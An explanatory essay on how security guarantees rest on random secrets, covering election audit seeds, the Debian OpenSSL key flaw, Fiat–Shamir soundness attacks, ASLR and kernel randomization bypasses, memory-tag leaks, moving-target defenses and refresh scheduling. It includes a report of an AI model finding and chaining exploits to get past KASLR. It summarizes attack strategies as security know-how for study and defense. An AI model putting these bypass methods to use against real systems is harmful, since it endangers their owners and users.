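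Suppose someone has falsified 5% of the machine records in a large election, and auditors compare 100 random ballots with their records. The chance that they see no falsified record is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if the cheat knows the seed used to pick the ballots before he falsifies the records, he can work out which ballots will be drawn and leave those 100 records alone, so the auditors find nothing wrong. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) lists access to random bits among the assumptions behind these audits and warns that compromised randomness can lead an audit to approve the wrong winner. To prevent such cheating, *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) asks officials to generate the seed only after publishing the reported outcome and the vote records.

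The order of the ballots matters as well as their contents. According to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), an adversary who knew the seed before the ballots were in their final order might be able to arrange them so that the sample reflected a dishonest outcome. The paper suggests that, for audits at polling places, drawing a seed locally once the ballots are in stacks may be safer than using one seed for a whole state.

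Paper ballots are harder to commit in advance than computer files, which can be hashed. The ballots sit in storage for some time after Colorado publishes the list of those it will audit, and a cheat with access to them would know exactly which ones to swap. The guarantee therefore also depends on physical security. Colorado requires sealed containers and a log of who handled them, and the audit board has to check the seals against the log before it examines any ballots.

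Publishing the draw also protects the public from officials who might choose the ballots they want. If auditors picked the sample privately, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was random. With a published seed, anyone can run the formula and confirm the list. *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) reports that ten employees of the Pennsylvania Department of State rolled the dice on a livestream in November 2026. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports a similar broadcast for Texas's first such audit.

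One crooked roller among many can do only limited damage. If he controls the last of the 20 digits, he can see the other 19, work out the sample for each of his ten possible rolls, and choose the one he likes best. Adding up the chances for the ten samples puts his chance of escaping detection at no more than about 6% in the example above, instead of 0.6%. That is much worse, but he still can't know which records will be sampled while he is falsifying them.

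A beacon, a public service that issues random values on a schedule, can replace dice. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a design from the beacon project of NIST, the US standards agency. The auditor first publishes a statement of what the audit will cover, then computes the seed by hashing that statement with a later beacon value. This avoids a dice-rolling ceremony, but it requires trust that nobody learned the beacon's value early.

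### When there is no draw to hide

A third group of guarantees concerns an average over all possible draws. Suppose a committee of nine leaves each decision to a random panel of three, which votes by majority. Two of the nine support a bad proposal, and a lobbyist can bribe one more.

There are 84 possible panels, and 7 of them include both supporters. If the lobbyist has to bribe someone before the committee draws the panel, 19 of the 84 panels will approve the proposal, a 23% chance. If he sees the panel first, he can bribe one of its members, and he succeeds whenever the panel already contains at least one supporter, which is true of 49 panels, or 58%. If the committee instead adopts whatever most of the 84 panels would decide, knowing every panel won't help him. Each member sits on only 28 panels, so one bribe can raise the number that approve to at most 7 + 28 = 35, and he needs more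 than 42.

The committee has used the same distribution each time, but its last rule doesn't depend on a draw. The distribution fully determines that rule, and Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the distribution, so there is nothing to keep secret.

Most defenders can't count every possible draw, so they estimate the average from a sample, which can mislead them. If the committee consulted only five panels and announced them in advance, the lobbyist could choose whom to bribe accordingly. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by the answer a model gives most often under random noise. Its guarantee is about an average, but its users estimate that average by sampling, so attacks on the random numbers can still matter. Some guarantees about a distribution also require the draw itself to be secret. For example, anyone who learns the noise added to a published figure for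 privacy can subtract it.

### Keys that looked random

Every calculation so far takes the distribution as given. If the defender is wrong about the distribution, the protection may be missing even when the calculation is correct.

In May 2008 the developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, announced that its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had been generating predictable random numbers. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, traced the fault to an incorrect change that Debian had made to the library. The first faulty version had entered Debian's development branch on 17 September 2006. The affected keys included those used to log in to remote machines and to secure web connections. According to Debian's *CVE-2008-0166*, the flaw made it easier for remote attackers to guess keys.

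A key's length does not show how many different keys its generator could have produced. If a generator has only 65,536 possible starting points, a 2,048-bit key from it has at most 16 bits of entropy, and an attacker can run the generator from every starting point and keep the results. To its owner, the key looks ordinary. Weimer's advisory promised a detector that would help owners find known weak keys, but an attacker could also compile a list of them.

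Installing the corrected library did not repair existing keys, so Weimer strongly recommended that users replace all of them. He also told them to treat as compromised any key for DSA, a method of signing digital documents, that they had ever used for signing on an affected system, even if it had been generated properly elsewhere. Each DSA signature uses a new secret random number, and anyone who guesses that number can work out the signing key from the signature, so signing with a predictable number left even a good key unprotected.

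### Provers who draw their own challenges

In Freivalds's check, the customer must draw *r* only after receiving the answer. Many cryptographic proofs work the same way. A prover commits to some values, and a verifier replies with a random challenge, which the prover must answer. This is awkward if the prover wants to publish one proof for thousands of strangers to check. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover compute the challenge himself by applying a hash function to everything he has committed to so far. Readers can recompute the hash to confirm that he didn't pick a convenient challenge.

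In the matrix example, the contractor would compute *r* from a hash of *A*, *B* and *C*. Nothing is secret, and he knows *r* before he sends anything. But if he changes *C* to suit *r*, the hash gives him a different *r*. He therefore still has to commit before *r* is drawn, provided that the hash covers everything he has to commit to. If it covered only *A* and *B*, he could compute *r* first and then design a false *C* to match. Several modern proof systems have had this kind of flaw because their hash left out the statement to be proved.

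Even with a complete hash, Fiat–Shamir lets the contractor retry in private. A live customer who catches a wrong answer will presumably stop hiring him, but here he can generate one false *C* after another, compute *r* for each, and publish only the one that passes. At 20 rounds he needs about a million tries on average, which a computer can manage. Matching the protection of a 128-bit key takes about 128 rounds, or 384 million multiplications for matrices of 1,000 rows, which is still less than half the work of redoing the matrix multiplication.

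The standard security proof for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash as a random function that everyone can consult but nobody can predict, an idealization called the random oracle model. Real hash functions are short public programs. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that are secure with the idealized hash and insecure with every real one, but people had designed those protocols to fail. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the same thing happens to a class of protocols that *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) describes as natural and in practical use.

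These protocols prove that a given program produces a given output. Roughly, the attacker writes a program that contains a copy of the hash function. The program can then compute the verifier's challenge and adjust its own values to it, so the verifier accepts a false claim about the program's output. A perfectly random function has no code to copy, so the idealized security proof doesn't cover such programs.

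How much this matters is in dispute. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the situations the attack covers "still highly contrived" and distinguished them from natural ones. He thought it more important that nobody can now give a general proof of security for Fiat–Shamir. The program in the attack is contrived in that no honest person would have a reason to write it, but Fenzi observes that in modern proof systems the program often comes from an adversary.

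Fenzi extends the attack to systems that first translate a program into a set of equations and then prove something about the equations. If the translation is flexible enough, whoever controls the program can prove false statements, and variants of two published proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. This happens when a cheating prover can prepare an acceptable-looking proof before he is tied to a particular statement. As a remedy, Fenzi proposes computing the first challenge from the equations instead of from the program that generates them. He proves that the system is then as sound as the underlying protocol would be for equations that didn't come from a program, so its soundness still depends on how sound that protocol is with a real hash function.

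## How long does a randomized memory layout hold off an attacker?

Most operating systems and web browsers are written in C and C++, languages that let a program write to memory without checking that it is writing in the right place. If a program reserves 64 bytes for a line of text and then copies in a line of 200, the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That often includes a return address, the location of the code that the program will run when it finishes its current task. An attacker who controls that address can choose what the program does next.

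The attacker still has to know which address to write. Attackers used to send their own instructions and point the return address at them. Operating systems now block this with W^X, a rule that no part of memory can be both writable and executable. So attackers point to code already in memory, typically in the C library, a collection of standard functions that nearly every Unix program loads. If the library were always in the same place, one address would work against every copy of the program.

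Address space layout randomization (ASLR) moves the library and other large regions of memory to random locations, in many systems each time a program starts. The attacker can still use the bug to overwrite the return address, but overwriting it with a wrong address usually crashes the program. The locations have to stay secret for as long as the program runs.

### 216 seconds

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured how long a randomized memory layout delays an attacker who already has a bug to exploit. They attacked Apache, a popular web server, on a 32-bit Linux machine with address-space layout randomization (ASLR) provided by PaX, a security add-on. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so they planted one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to find a bug.

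PaX randomized only 16 of the 32 bits in the library's address. The operating system allocates memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, which fixes the last 12 bits, and PaX left the top 4 alone to keep large stretches of memory free. That leaves 65,536 possible positions. PaX also gave the stack, the region that holds return addresses, 24 random bits, and earlier attacks of this kind had to guess both locations. Shacham and colleagues used addresses that the program had left on the stack, so those 24 bits gave no protection.

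Apache handles connections in child processes, which inherit their parent's memory layout. A wrong guess crashed one child, and the parent replaced it with another that had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang instead of closing at once. The attacker could therefore try the positions in order and would need about 32,768 guesses on average. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. Drawing a new layout after every crash would only have doubled the expected number of guesses.

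Each wrong guess causes a crash, so a monitoring program could notice the attack. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help much. If the monitor shuts the server down, anyone who can trigger the crash can take the site offline, and they cite reports from 2000 that Amazon lost about $180,000 for each hour of downtime. If the monitor alerts an administrator, the administrator has less than four minutes on average to diagnose and fix the problem. If it reacts only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and expect to finish in two and a half days. Blocking the sender fails against someone who controls thousands of hijacked computers, each of which needs to make only one guess. The bound *q*/2ᵇ from the discussion of keys is useful only if the defender can limit the number of guesses *q*, which is hard on a public server.

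### What 64-bit systems changed

Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising solution was to move to 64-bit computers, where they expected at least 40 bits to be available for randomization. At 300 guesses a second, 2⁴⁰ guesses would take about 116 years.

Current systems provide much less than that. On common Intel-type processors, a program's own addresses have 47 usable bits, and page alignment again fixes the last 12, so at most 35 can be random. Regions such as the stack also need room to grow, which rules out some positions. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) estimated the actual entropy from millions of recorded addresses on three desktop systems. The table's time column shows how long 2ᵇ guesses take at 300 a second, a rate the study describes as realistic.

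| System | Region | Entropy (bits) | Time for 2ᵇ guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux, kernel 5.17 | C library | 28.8 | about 19 days |
| Linux, kernel 6.4 | C library | 19.0 | about 30 minutes |
| Windows 11 | Libraries | 19.0 | about 30 minutes |
| Windows 11 | Main program | 17.0 | about 7 minutes |
| macOS 13 on Apple's M1 chip | Main program | 11.6 | about 10 seconds |

The two Linux rows differ because newer versions of Linux place large files in blocks of 2 million bytes instead of 4,096, a change made for faster memory handling and unrelated to security. Blocks that size can start in far fewer places, and the C library is just large enough to be affected. Its location lost almost 10 bits of randomness, which makes an attacker's search about 900 times shorter.

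To check the estimate, *The Illusion of Randomness* attacked an old version of sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, through a flaw disclosed in 2021. With 19 bits of randomness, the attack should take 524,288 attempts on average. Over 500 runs, it averaged 555,765 attempts and took just under 33 minutes. Running eight copies in parallel cut that to about four minutes. The versions tested are now a few years old, so the figures in the table may have changed, but the Linux case shows that an update can unintentionally remove most of a system's protection.

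Even accurate entropy figures can overstate the protection. An attacker who controls a lot of memory can fill it with copies of the same data, so that many addresses work instead of one. *The Illusion of Randomness* calculates that this technique, applied to a 2023 Linux flaw, raises the chance of success to 1 in 4,096 per try, so guessing takes about 14 seconds. On Windows, the positions of memory that programs request while running follow a triangular distribution, so an attacker who guesses near the middle succeeds more often than the entropy suggests.

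Windows and macOS also choose the location of the libraries only once, when the computer starts, and every program uses that location until the next restart. An attacker who can already run a program on the machine, and wants to take over a more privileged one, can look up the location in his own program instead of guessing it.

### One leaked address

An attacker who learns a single address can often work out thousands of others, because ASLR moves a whole library by one random amount. Suppose one function is 1,000 bytes from the start of a library and another is 251,000 bytes from the start. The attacker knows both distances because he has his own copy of the library. If a bug reveals that the first function is at address 4,096,001,000, he can calculate that the library starts at 4,096,000,000 and the second function is at 4,096,251,000.

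An attacker who learns a library's address from a leak doesn't have to guess it, even if the address has 128 random bits. Programs leak addresses through ordinary bugs, for example by sending back more of their memory than someone asked for. In *Poking Holes in Information Hiding* (2016), Oikonomopoulos, Athanasopoulos and colleagues considered such bugs so abundant that ASLR by itself was no longer a strong defense against advanced attacks.

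*HAVE* (2026) compared attacks with and without a leaked address in a test system with ASLR and other protections switched on. A blind stack overflow succeeded in none of 100 trials, but an attack using a bug that reveals an address still succeeded in 33%. However, 100 trials provide little evidence about an attacker who can make a million guesses.

Shuffling every function separately would make one leaked address much less useful, but Shacham and colleagues found two obstacles. Code inside a library often refers to other code by its distance, which shuffling would change. Programs also save memory by sharing one copy of each library, which they can't do if each program orders the functions differently. The researchers found no design that avoided these problems without introducing others. Shuffling also doesn't slow down an attacker who, like theirs, needs to guess the address of only one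 function.

A leaked address from one region of memory can also help an attacker locate another. Linux places the heap, where programs keep much of their working data, a random distance after the main program. *The Illusion of Randomness* found that this distance has only 13 bits of entropy. An attacker who learns an address on the heap can therefore find the main program in about 8,000 guesses, taking less than half a minute instead of about 19 days.

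Some defenses put their most sensitive data at a random address and keep no record of that address anywhere an attacker could read it. Oikonomopoulos and colleagues showed that an attacker can still find the data by measuring the empty space around it. If he can make the program request very large blocks of memory, each request succeeds or fails depending on whether the block fits into the largest gap. Each result rules out about half of the remaining possible sizes for that gap, so a few dozen requests can replace hundreds of millions of guesses. A failed request need not crash the program, so the search can leave little or no trace. The attack assumes a strong attacker who can already read and write the program's memory, which is the kind of attacker these defenses are meant to stop.

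### The kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls everything else on the machine. Kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) hides where the kernel's code and data are. A wrong guess can crash the whole computer, so repeated guessing is a much worse option for an attacker than it was against Apache.

On many Android phones, some of these addresses aren't random. Google's security research team Project Zero reported in November 2025 that the kernel can also reach its data through a region called the linear mapping, which covers all physical memory. This region starts at the same address on every Android phone of the type the team examined. Google's Pixel phones also load the kernel into the same part of physical memory every time they start, so an attacker can calculate a valid address for any piece of a Pixel's kernel data in advance, without a leak. The attacker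 can't run code through these addresses but can change data, which is often enough for an attack.

Linux developers gave up randomizing the linear mapping to leave room for adding memory while the system is running. Project Zero points out that more engineering work could have allowed both. It reported the fixed mapping to the Linux kernel team and the fixed loading address to Google's Pixel team, and both teams considered the behavior intended.

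Phones that load the kernel at a random physical address are still exposed. On a Samsung S23, Project Zero ran a program that took up about 5 gigabytes of memory, restarted the phone, and repeated this 100 times. The program received certain physical pages in every run. An attacker can put chosen data in those pages and work out its kernel addresses from the linear mapping.

Where the kernel does use random locations, the time an operation takes can reveal them. Processors keep a small store of recently used addresses, and looking up an address is faster if it is in that store. In *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad*, Maar, Giner and colleagues (2025) examined 127 defenses in the Linux kernel and found three that made these timing differences precise enough to locate important kernel data. The attacks took between 0.3 and 17.8 seconds on recent Intel processors, with almost no false positives.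 One of the three defenses changes how the kernel arranges its heap, another changes how it arranges its stack, and the third enforces strict memory permissions. Maar and colleagues argue that the stack defense makes the system less secure overall.

Project Zero said that neither it nor Google's threat intelligence group had yet seen anyone use a hardware timing attack to bypass KASLR on Android outside the laboratory. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are impractical, because an attacker who can calculate the address doesn't need a timing attack.

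### Sixteen possible tags

Memory tagging uses a much smaller secret than a randomized layout but checks it much more often. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), for example, attaches a 4-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory and stores a matching tag in each pointer, the value a program uses to refer to a location. On every access, the processor compares the two tags and reports a fault if they differ.

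If the tags are random, a blind guess succeeds with probability 1 in 16, far higher than the 1 in 480 million for guessing the address of a Linux library with 28.8 bits of entropy. But a wrong guess usually crashes the program and alerts its operators, and the attacker may have to guess again for every new block he touches. An attack that needs three correct, independent guesses succeeds with probability 1 in 4,096. Knowing the memory layout doesn't help the attacker, because an address alone no longer gives him access.

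With only 16 possible tags, the protection depends on the attacker being unable to test guesses without causing a crash. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test them safely on Google's Pixel 8. To save time, processors start on instructions before knowing whether they are needed, and discard the results if they aren't. A wrong tag in discarded work causes no crash, but it can affect which data the processor has loaded, and the attacker can detect this by timing memory accesses. He can therefore try all 16 tags unnoticed. The attack revealed the right tag more than 95% of the time in under four seconds, and the researchers used it against both the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel.

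Brand (2023), also of Project Zero, had called MTE by far the most promising way to improve the security of C and C++ software but predicted that attacks of this kind would keep it from ending memory corruption. The responses to *TikTag* show some disagreement about who should keep tags secret. Android's security team accepted the finding as a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8. Chrome's security team decided not to fix the problem in its browser, because the affected part of Chrome had never guaranteed that tags would stay confidential.

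Apple introduced its own design in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes processors in which a tag's value can't affect the work they do ahead of time, which closes the leak that *TikTag* used. The system also frequently reseeds the generator that picks the tags, so that attackers can't predict them. Neighboring blocks of memory always get different tags, so an overflow straight from one block into the next fails even if the attacker knows the tags.

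Apple claims only to have made another kind of timing leak, Spectre variant 1, harder to exploit. It estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code to make an attack more than 95% reliable. Apple's own attack team also tried to rebuild real spyware attacks that had worked on earlier iPhones and could not get any of them to work on the new system. This is more informative than testing with artificial bugs, but Apple was testing its own product, and the test covers only attacks that the team could think of.

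### The price of a second bug

Defenders of ASLR don't claim that it stops an attacker who has a leak, but one argument for it is that it adds almost no overhead. According to *LIPPEN* (2026), which proposes a stronger defense, ordinary ASLR provides 19 to 28 bits of entropy without extra memory or changes to programs. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) added it to a small operating system that runs a single application, and report that this added little complexity. However, Shacham and colleagues noted in 2004 that randomized programs are harder to debug and support.

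ASLR also works much better against an attacker who gets only one try. Someone who crashes a phone's kernel may not get another chance before the owner installs an update. A single blind guess almost never works against 28.8 bits of randomness, and it fails more than 99.999% of the time against 19 bits. But at 19 bits, an attacker who doesn't care which machines he breaks into can try once on each of ten million and expect to succeed on about 19. At 28.8 bits, he would most likely break into none.

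The strongest argument for ASLR is that it forces the attacker to find two bugs instead of one. A bug that lets him write to kernel memory isn't enough if he doesn't know what he would be overwriting, so he also needs a bug that lets him read an address. How much this helps depends on how hard bugs are to find, which AI systems are changing.

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model could find and exploit unknown bugs in every major operating system. They wrote that defenses that make attacks tedious but not impossible may become considerably weaker, because language models get through tedious steps quickly. They report that the model took hours to write some attacks that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. But they count KASLR, which randomizes the kernel's memory layout, among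 the "hard barriers" that remain important, along with W^X.

Their own results give some reason to doubt that KASLR is a hard barrier in every case. In nearly a dozen examples, the model combined two to four bugs to take over a Linux machine on which it could already run programs, and some of these attacks used one bug to get past KASLR. The model also found a place where the kernel deliberately reveals an address. KASLR stops an attacker only while he has no leak he can reach, and if he can have a model search for leaks, the extra bug he needs to get past it takes less work to find too.

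Attackers who can't run programs on the machine have fewer ways to find a leak that reveals the kernel's location. The model found many Linux bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defenses in general, so this doesn't show how much KASLR contributed. On FreeBSD, another operating system, the model did turn a network bug into full control of the machine. FreeBSD doesn't randomize where its kernel is loaded, so the attack didn't need a leak. But the affected code also lacked another standard protection against stack overflows, so KASLR alone might not have stopped the attack.

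Anthropic was testing its own model, and more than 99% of the bugs it had found were still unpatched when it published, so outsiders could not check most of the claims.

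## Does changing the secret regularly help?

An address that leaks from a program stays correct until the program's code moves. With ordinary ASLR, the code moves only when the program restarts, and a server can run for months between restarts. A *moving-target defense* changes the secret while the system stays in service, and each change is called a re-randomization. The secret might be a memory layout, a key that scrambles a program's instructions, a password, or which of several versions of a program is running.

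Changing the secret regularly is meant to make whatever an attacker learns out of date before he can use it. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) argues that the benefit is often much smaller than one would expect and depends on how the attacker tries to find the secret.

### Guessing a secret that keeps changing

Re-randomization at most doubles the work for an attacker who can only guess. Shacham and colleagues derived this limit for their attack on Apache, where the C library could be in any of 65,536 positions.

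If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can try the 65,536 positions in order. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so he needs about 32,768 guesses on average.

If the server draws a new layout after every guess, a wrong guess rules nothing out. Let *m* be the average number of guesses the attacker needs. The first guess fails with probability 65,535/65,536, and a failure leaves the attacker back at the start. So *m* = 1 + (65,535/65,536) × *m*, which gives *m* = 65,536.

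Re-randomizing more than once between guesses adds nothing, since the next guess still succeeds with probability 1/65,536. Any schedule therefore adds the equivalent of at most one bit of entropy, which would lengthen the Apache attack from 216 seconds to about seven minutes. Evans and colleagues point out that a factor of two rarely matters. Doubling the time leaves an attack on an easily guessed secret quick, and an attack on a hard-to-guess secret was already slow.

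Even the doubling applies only to long attacks. An attacker who gets only ten guesses has almost exactly the same chance either way.

### The age of a leak

Re-randomization can help much more against an attacker who has a leak, because he must use the leaked information before the layout changes. Suppose he learns an address and needs 10 seconds to prepare and send an attack that uses it. If the layout changes every second, the address is always out of date by then. If it changes every 60 seconds, the attack works whenever the leak happens in the first 50 seconds of the interval. A leak at a random moment therefore gives him a 50/60 (83%) chance of success, and two independent attempts give him a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If he knows when the layout changes, he can trigger the leak just afterward and succeed every time.

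More generally, if the attacker needs *t* seconds to use a leak and the layout changes every *T* seconds, a randomly timed leak is useful with probability 1 − *t*/*T* when *t* is less than *T*, and never otherwise.

| Time needed to use the leak | New layout every 60 s | Every 1 s | Every 0.05 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 s | 99.8% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.01 s | 99.98% | 99% | 80% |

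An attacker can need much less than ten seconds, because software can build the attack automatically from the leaked address. Evans and colleagues put the delay at about two round trips over the network, which is often a fraction of a second. In *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures*, Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues (2015) concluded that an earlier system, which could change its layout as often as once a second, was too slow even against remote attackers who need several round trips.

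### Losing partial progress

Some attackers learn a secret piece by piece. One defense scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key and unscrambles them just before they run, so code an attacker injects turns into gibberish. A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values. But if the server's behavior lets the attacker test one byte at a time, for example by timing a key comparison, finding the key takes at most 1,024 probes, and 514 on average.

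Changing the key makes him start again from the first byte. To finish within 100 probes, he has to be lucky with all four bytes. Of the 256⁴ possible keys, about 3.9 million are within reach of 100 probes, so his chance against each key is about 1 in 1,095. The same calculation for other intervals gives these figures:

| New key after every | Chance of finding each key | Average number of probes |
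| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,095 | 110,000 |
| 50 probes | 1 in 18,600 | 930,000 |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion |

Changing the key after every 100 probes multiplies the attacker's work by more than 200. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply here because it assumes that a guess is either completely right or useless, which would leave the attacker no partial progress to lose.

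Even so, Evans and colleagues consider a change every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. A server can receive 110,000 probes in about six minutes at 300 a second. They report that changing such keys every 100 milliseconds slowed programs by 14% on average. When keys change that often, an attacker who sends 300 probes a second gets 30 per key and needs over four hours on average, while one who sends 1,000 a second gets 100 per key and needs less than two minutes. The protection therefore depends heavily on how fast the attacker can probe, which the defender may not know.

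A defender can also change the secret after certain events, such as a crash. But an attacker may find a way to probe without triggering the event, much as the attack on the Pixel 8 tested memory tags without causing a crash. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest combining timed changes with changes after suspicious events.

### Moving code while it runs

Shacham and colleagues wrote in 2004 that re-randomizing a running C program was not feasible. A program stores the addresses of its own code in many places, and moving the code makes all of them wrong. If the system fails to update even one, the program will probably crash when it uses that address.

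Bigelow and colleagues built TASR, a system that does this for many C programs. A modified compiler records where the program keeps addresses of code, and the operating system uses these records to correct the addresses after each move. Programs that store code addresses as other types of data must be changed by hand.

TASR moves a program's code after the program produces output and before it processes the next input, rather than at fixed intervals. A remote attacker learns about the program from its output and can use what he has learned only by sending more input. However fast his network is, a leaked code address is out of date by the time the program processes his next message, so he has to guess again. TASR also avoids unnecessary work while a program computes without communicating.

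On a standard set of test programs, TASR slowed execution by 2.1% on average and 10.1% at worst. But these programs mostly calculate, so TASR rarely had to move their code. It moved code only twice in the program that slowed by 10.1%, and never in another that slowed by 5.5%. The overhead came mainly from the extra records that TASR keeps, so these results are a poor guide to the slowdown on a busy web server, a limitation that Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge.

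Bigelow and colleagues also attacked a vulnerable version of the web server Nginx with an existing tool that finds an address byte by byte. They report that this method reduces the expected number of guesses on 64-bit Linux from about 134 million to 640. Against TASR, the tool failed in the first of its six stages because it obtained an address that was no longer valid and then searched endlessly from that address.

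The test shows that TASR stops this tool, but the tool's makers designed it for programs whose layout stays the same, and it didn't adapt. An attacker who knows about TASR would look for something it doesn't move, and Bigelow and colleagues identify data as one such target. TASR moves code but not data, because C programs often treat data addresses as ordinary numbers and the system can't reliably tell them apart. The attacker can therefore still change data whose location has leaked. Sometimes he can also redirect the program through a stored code address without knowing its current value, because he knows where the program keeps it. This gives him far less freedom than an ordinary attack, since he can reach only code that the program already has addresses for. TASR also doesn't protect against code running inside the same program, such as a web page's scripts in a browser, which can read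 an address and use it without any output in between.

Shuffler (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016) does run on a timer. It prepares a rearranged copy of the code in the background, then switches the program over to it. It needs no changes to the program's source code, the compiler or the operating system. With a new layout every 50 milliseconds, it slowed a standard set of test programs by 14.9%. This figure isn't comparable with TASR's 2.1%, because Shuffler moved code throughout the test and TASR hardly moved any.

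Williams-King and colleagues argue that attackers will find the deadline very hard to meet because they are often tens of milliseconds away from the server. An attack that needs five round trips of 30 milliseconds takes 150 milliseconds, so the layout changes at least twice before it finishes. But an attacker in the same building may have a round trip of less than a millisecond, and could complete dozens before the next change. Jelesnianski (2022) also objects that Shuffler and similar systems depend on background work or approximate time limits and don't scale well.

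### Attacks that don't need the secret

Changing a secret regularly doesn't stop attacks that don't depend on it. For example, if a website passes form input to its database unchecked, an attacker may type database commands into the form. The attack works wherever the web server's code is in memory. Another attacker may overwrite only the last byte of an address, so that it points to a different function nearby. This works because the program has already filled in the random part of the address, and the two functions move together. Evans and colleagues conclude that re-randomization has no benefit against either kind of attack.

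Switching between versions of a program can even reduce security. Suppose a website can run on any of five server programs, and an attacker knows how to break into one of them. If the owner picks one at random and keeps it, there is a 20% chance that the site is vulnerable. If she rotates through all five, one per hour, the site is vulnerable 20% of the time. Rotation is no worse if the attacker needs lasting control, but if he needs only a few minutes to copy the customer database, he is certain to get his chance within five hours. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell also found settings in their mathematical models at which a moving-target defense makes the system it protects less secure. Such effects are hard to predict when defenses operate together. Pham and Philip, who worked on a test system with two moving-target defenses, wrote in 2018 that measuring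 the effects of these defenses remained mostly an open problem.

Running several versions of a program at the same time can avoid the need for a secret. Evans and colleagues describe a system that sends every input to two copies of a program whose memory addresses never overlap. An attack that relies on a particular address can work in at most one copy, and the system detects it when the other copy behaves differently. Guessing or leaking addresses doesn't help the attacker, since no address is valid in both copies. However, the server has to do the work twice and keep the copies closely synchronized, which is difficult for programs that do several things at once. Attacks that don't depend on addresses still work.

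### When to refresh

Frequent changes cost money, and a defender who can't afford many of them has to decide when to make them. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies this decision with a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of something, such as a server. Either player can move at any time, and a move always gives control to the player who makes it. Players can't see each other's moves and find out who was in control only by moving. Each move carries a penalty, and a player's score is the fraction of time they are in control minus their average penalty per unit of time.

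Suppose the defender reinstalls the server from a clean copy every 30 days, and each break-in costs the attacker the value of 3 days of control. When he breaks in, he learns when she last reinstalled it, so he can work out all the later dates and break in again right after each one. He controls the server almost all the time and pays 3/30 of its value, so his score is about 0.9. The defender pays for every reinstallation and gets almost nothing.

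She does better with exponentially distributed intervals, which make a reinstallation equally likely at every moment, so the attacker learns nothing about the next one from the date of the last. She could approximate this by rolling a 720-sided die every hour and reinstalling whenever it shows a 1, which also averages one reinstallation every 30 days. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best response, if attacking is worthwhile at all, is to break in at regular intervals, ignoring what he learns about her past moves.

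In this example, he breaks in about every 16 days under their formula. Some break-ins are wasted because he already has control, and after some reinstallations he takes days to return. Random timing takes away the advantage of knowing her schedule and lowers his score from 0.9 to 0.59, but he still controls the server about 78% of the time.

The defender can drive the attacker out by reinstalling more often than every 3 days on average. Breaking in then costs him more than it gains, so he does best to give up. This holds for both the regular and the random schedule, so random timing matters mainly to a defender for whom reinstalling that often is too expensive. If each reinstallation costs her the equivalent of half a day of control, driving him out costs about a sixth of the server's value. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making reinstallation cheap, for example by running servers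 as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that their owner can quickly replace with a clean copy.

If the attacker gets no information about the defender's moves, a regular schedule with a random starting date protects better than random intervals with the same average. Suppose an attacker breaks into a system at a random time. If the defender reinstalls it exactly every 30 days, he loses control after 15 days on average. If she instead reinstalls it with probability 1/30 each day, he keeps control for 30 days on average, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. Random intervals also let some leaks stay useful for longer. If a memory layout changes at exponentially distributed intervals that average one second, about one leak in 22,000 stays valid for the 10 seconds that the attacker needs. If the layout changes exactly every second, none do.

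A compromise is to wait a fixed time plus a random time after each move. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues against an attacker who learns the time of the last move, this raised the defender's score by 15% to 140% compared with purely random intervals. They did not prove that this schedule was the best.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to password resets, cryptographic key replacement and virtual machine refreshes. Passwords fit the basic game less well, because an attacker can check whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in, while a reset doesn't show the defender whether anyone had stolen the old one. If checking takes no effort, the attacker can find out about each reset soon after it happens, whatever schedule the defender uses. Random timing then no longer hides anything useful from him, and he is limited by the effort of stealing the new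 password.

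## Can a random seed stop an attacker from overloading a hash table?

An attacker can put a server out of action without taking control of it, by sending a modest amount of data that makes its algorithms run as slowly as possible. This is called an *algorithmic-complexity attack*, and hash tables are a common target. The usual defense is a random secret, or seed, which the program generates when it starts and uses to decide where each record goes.

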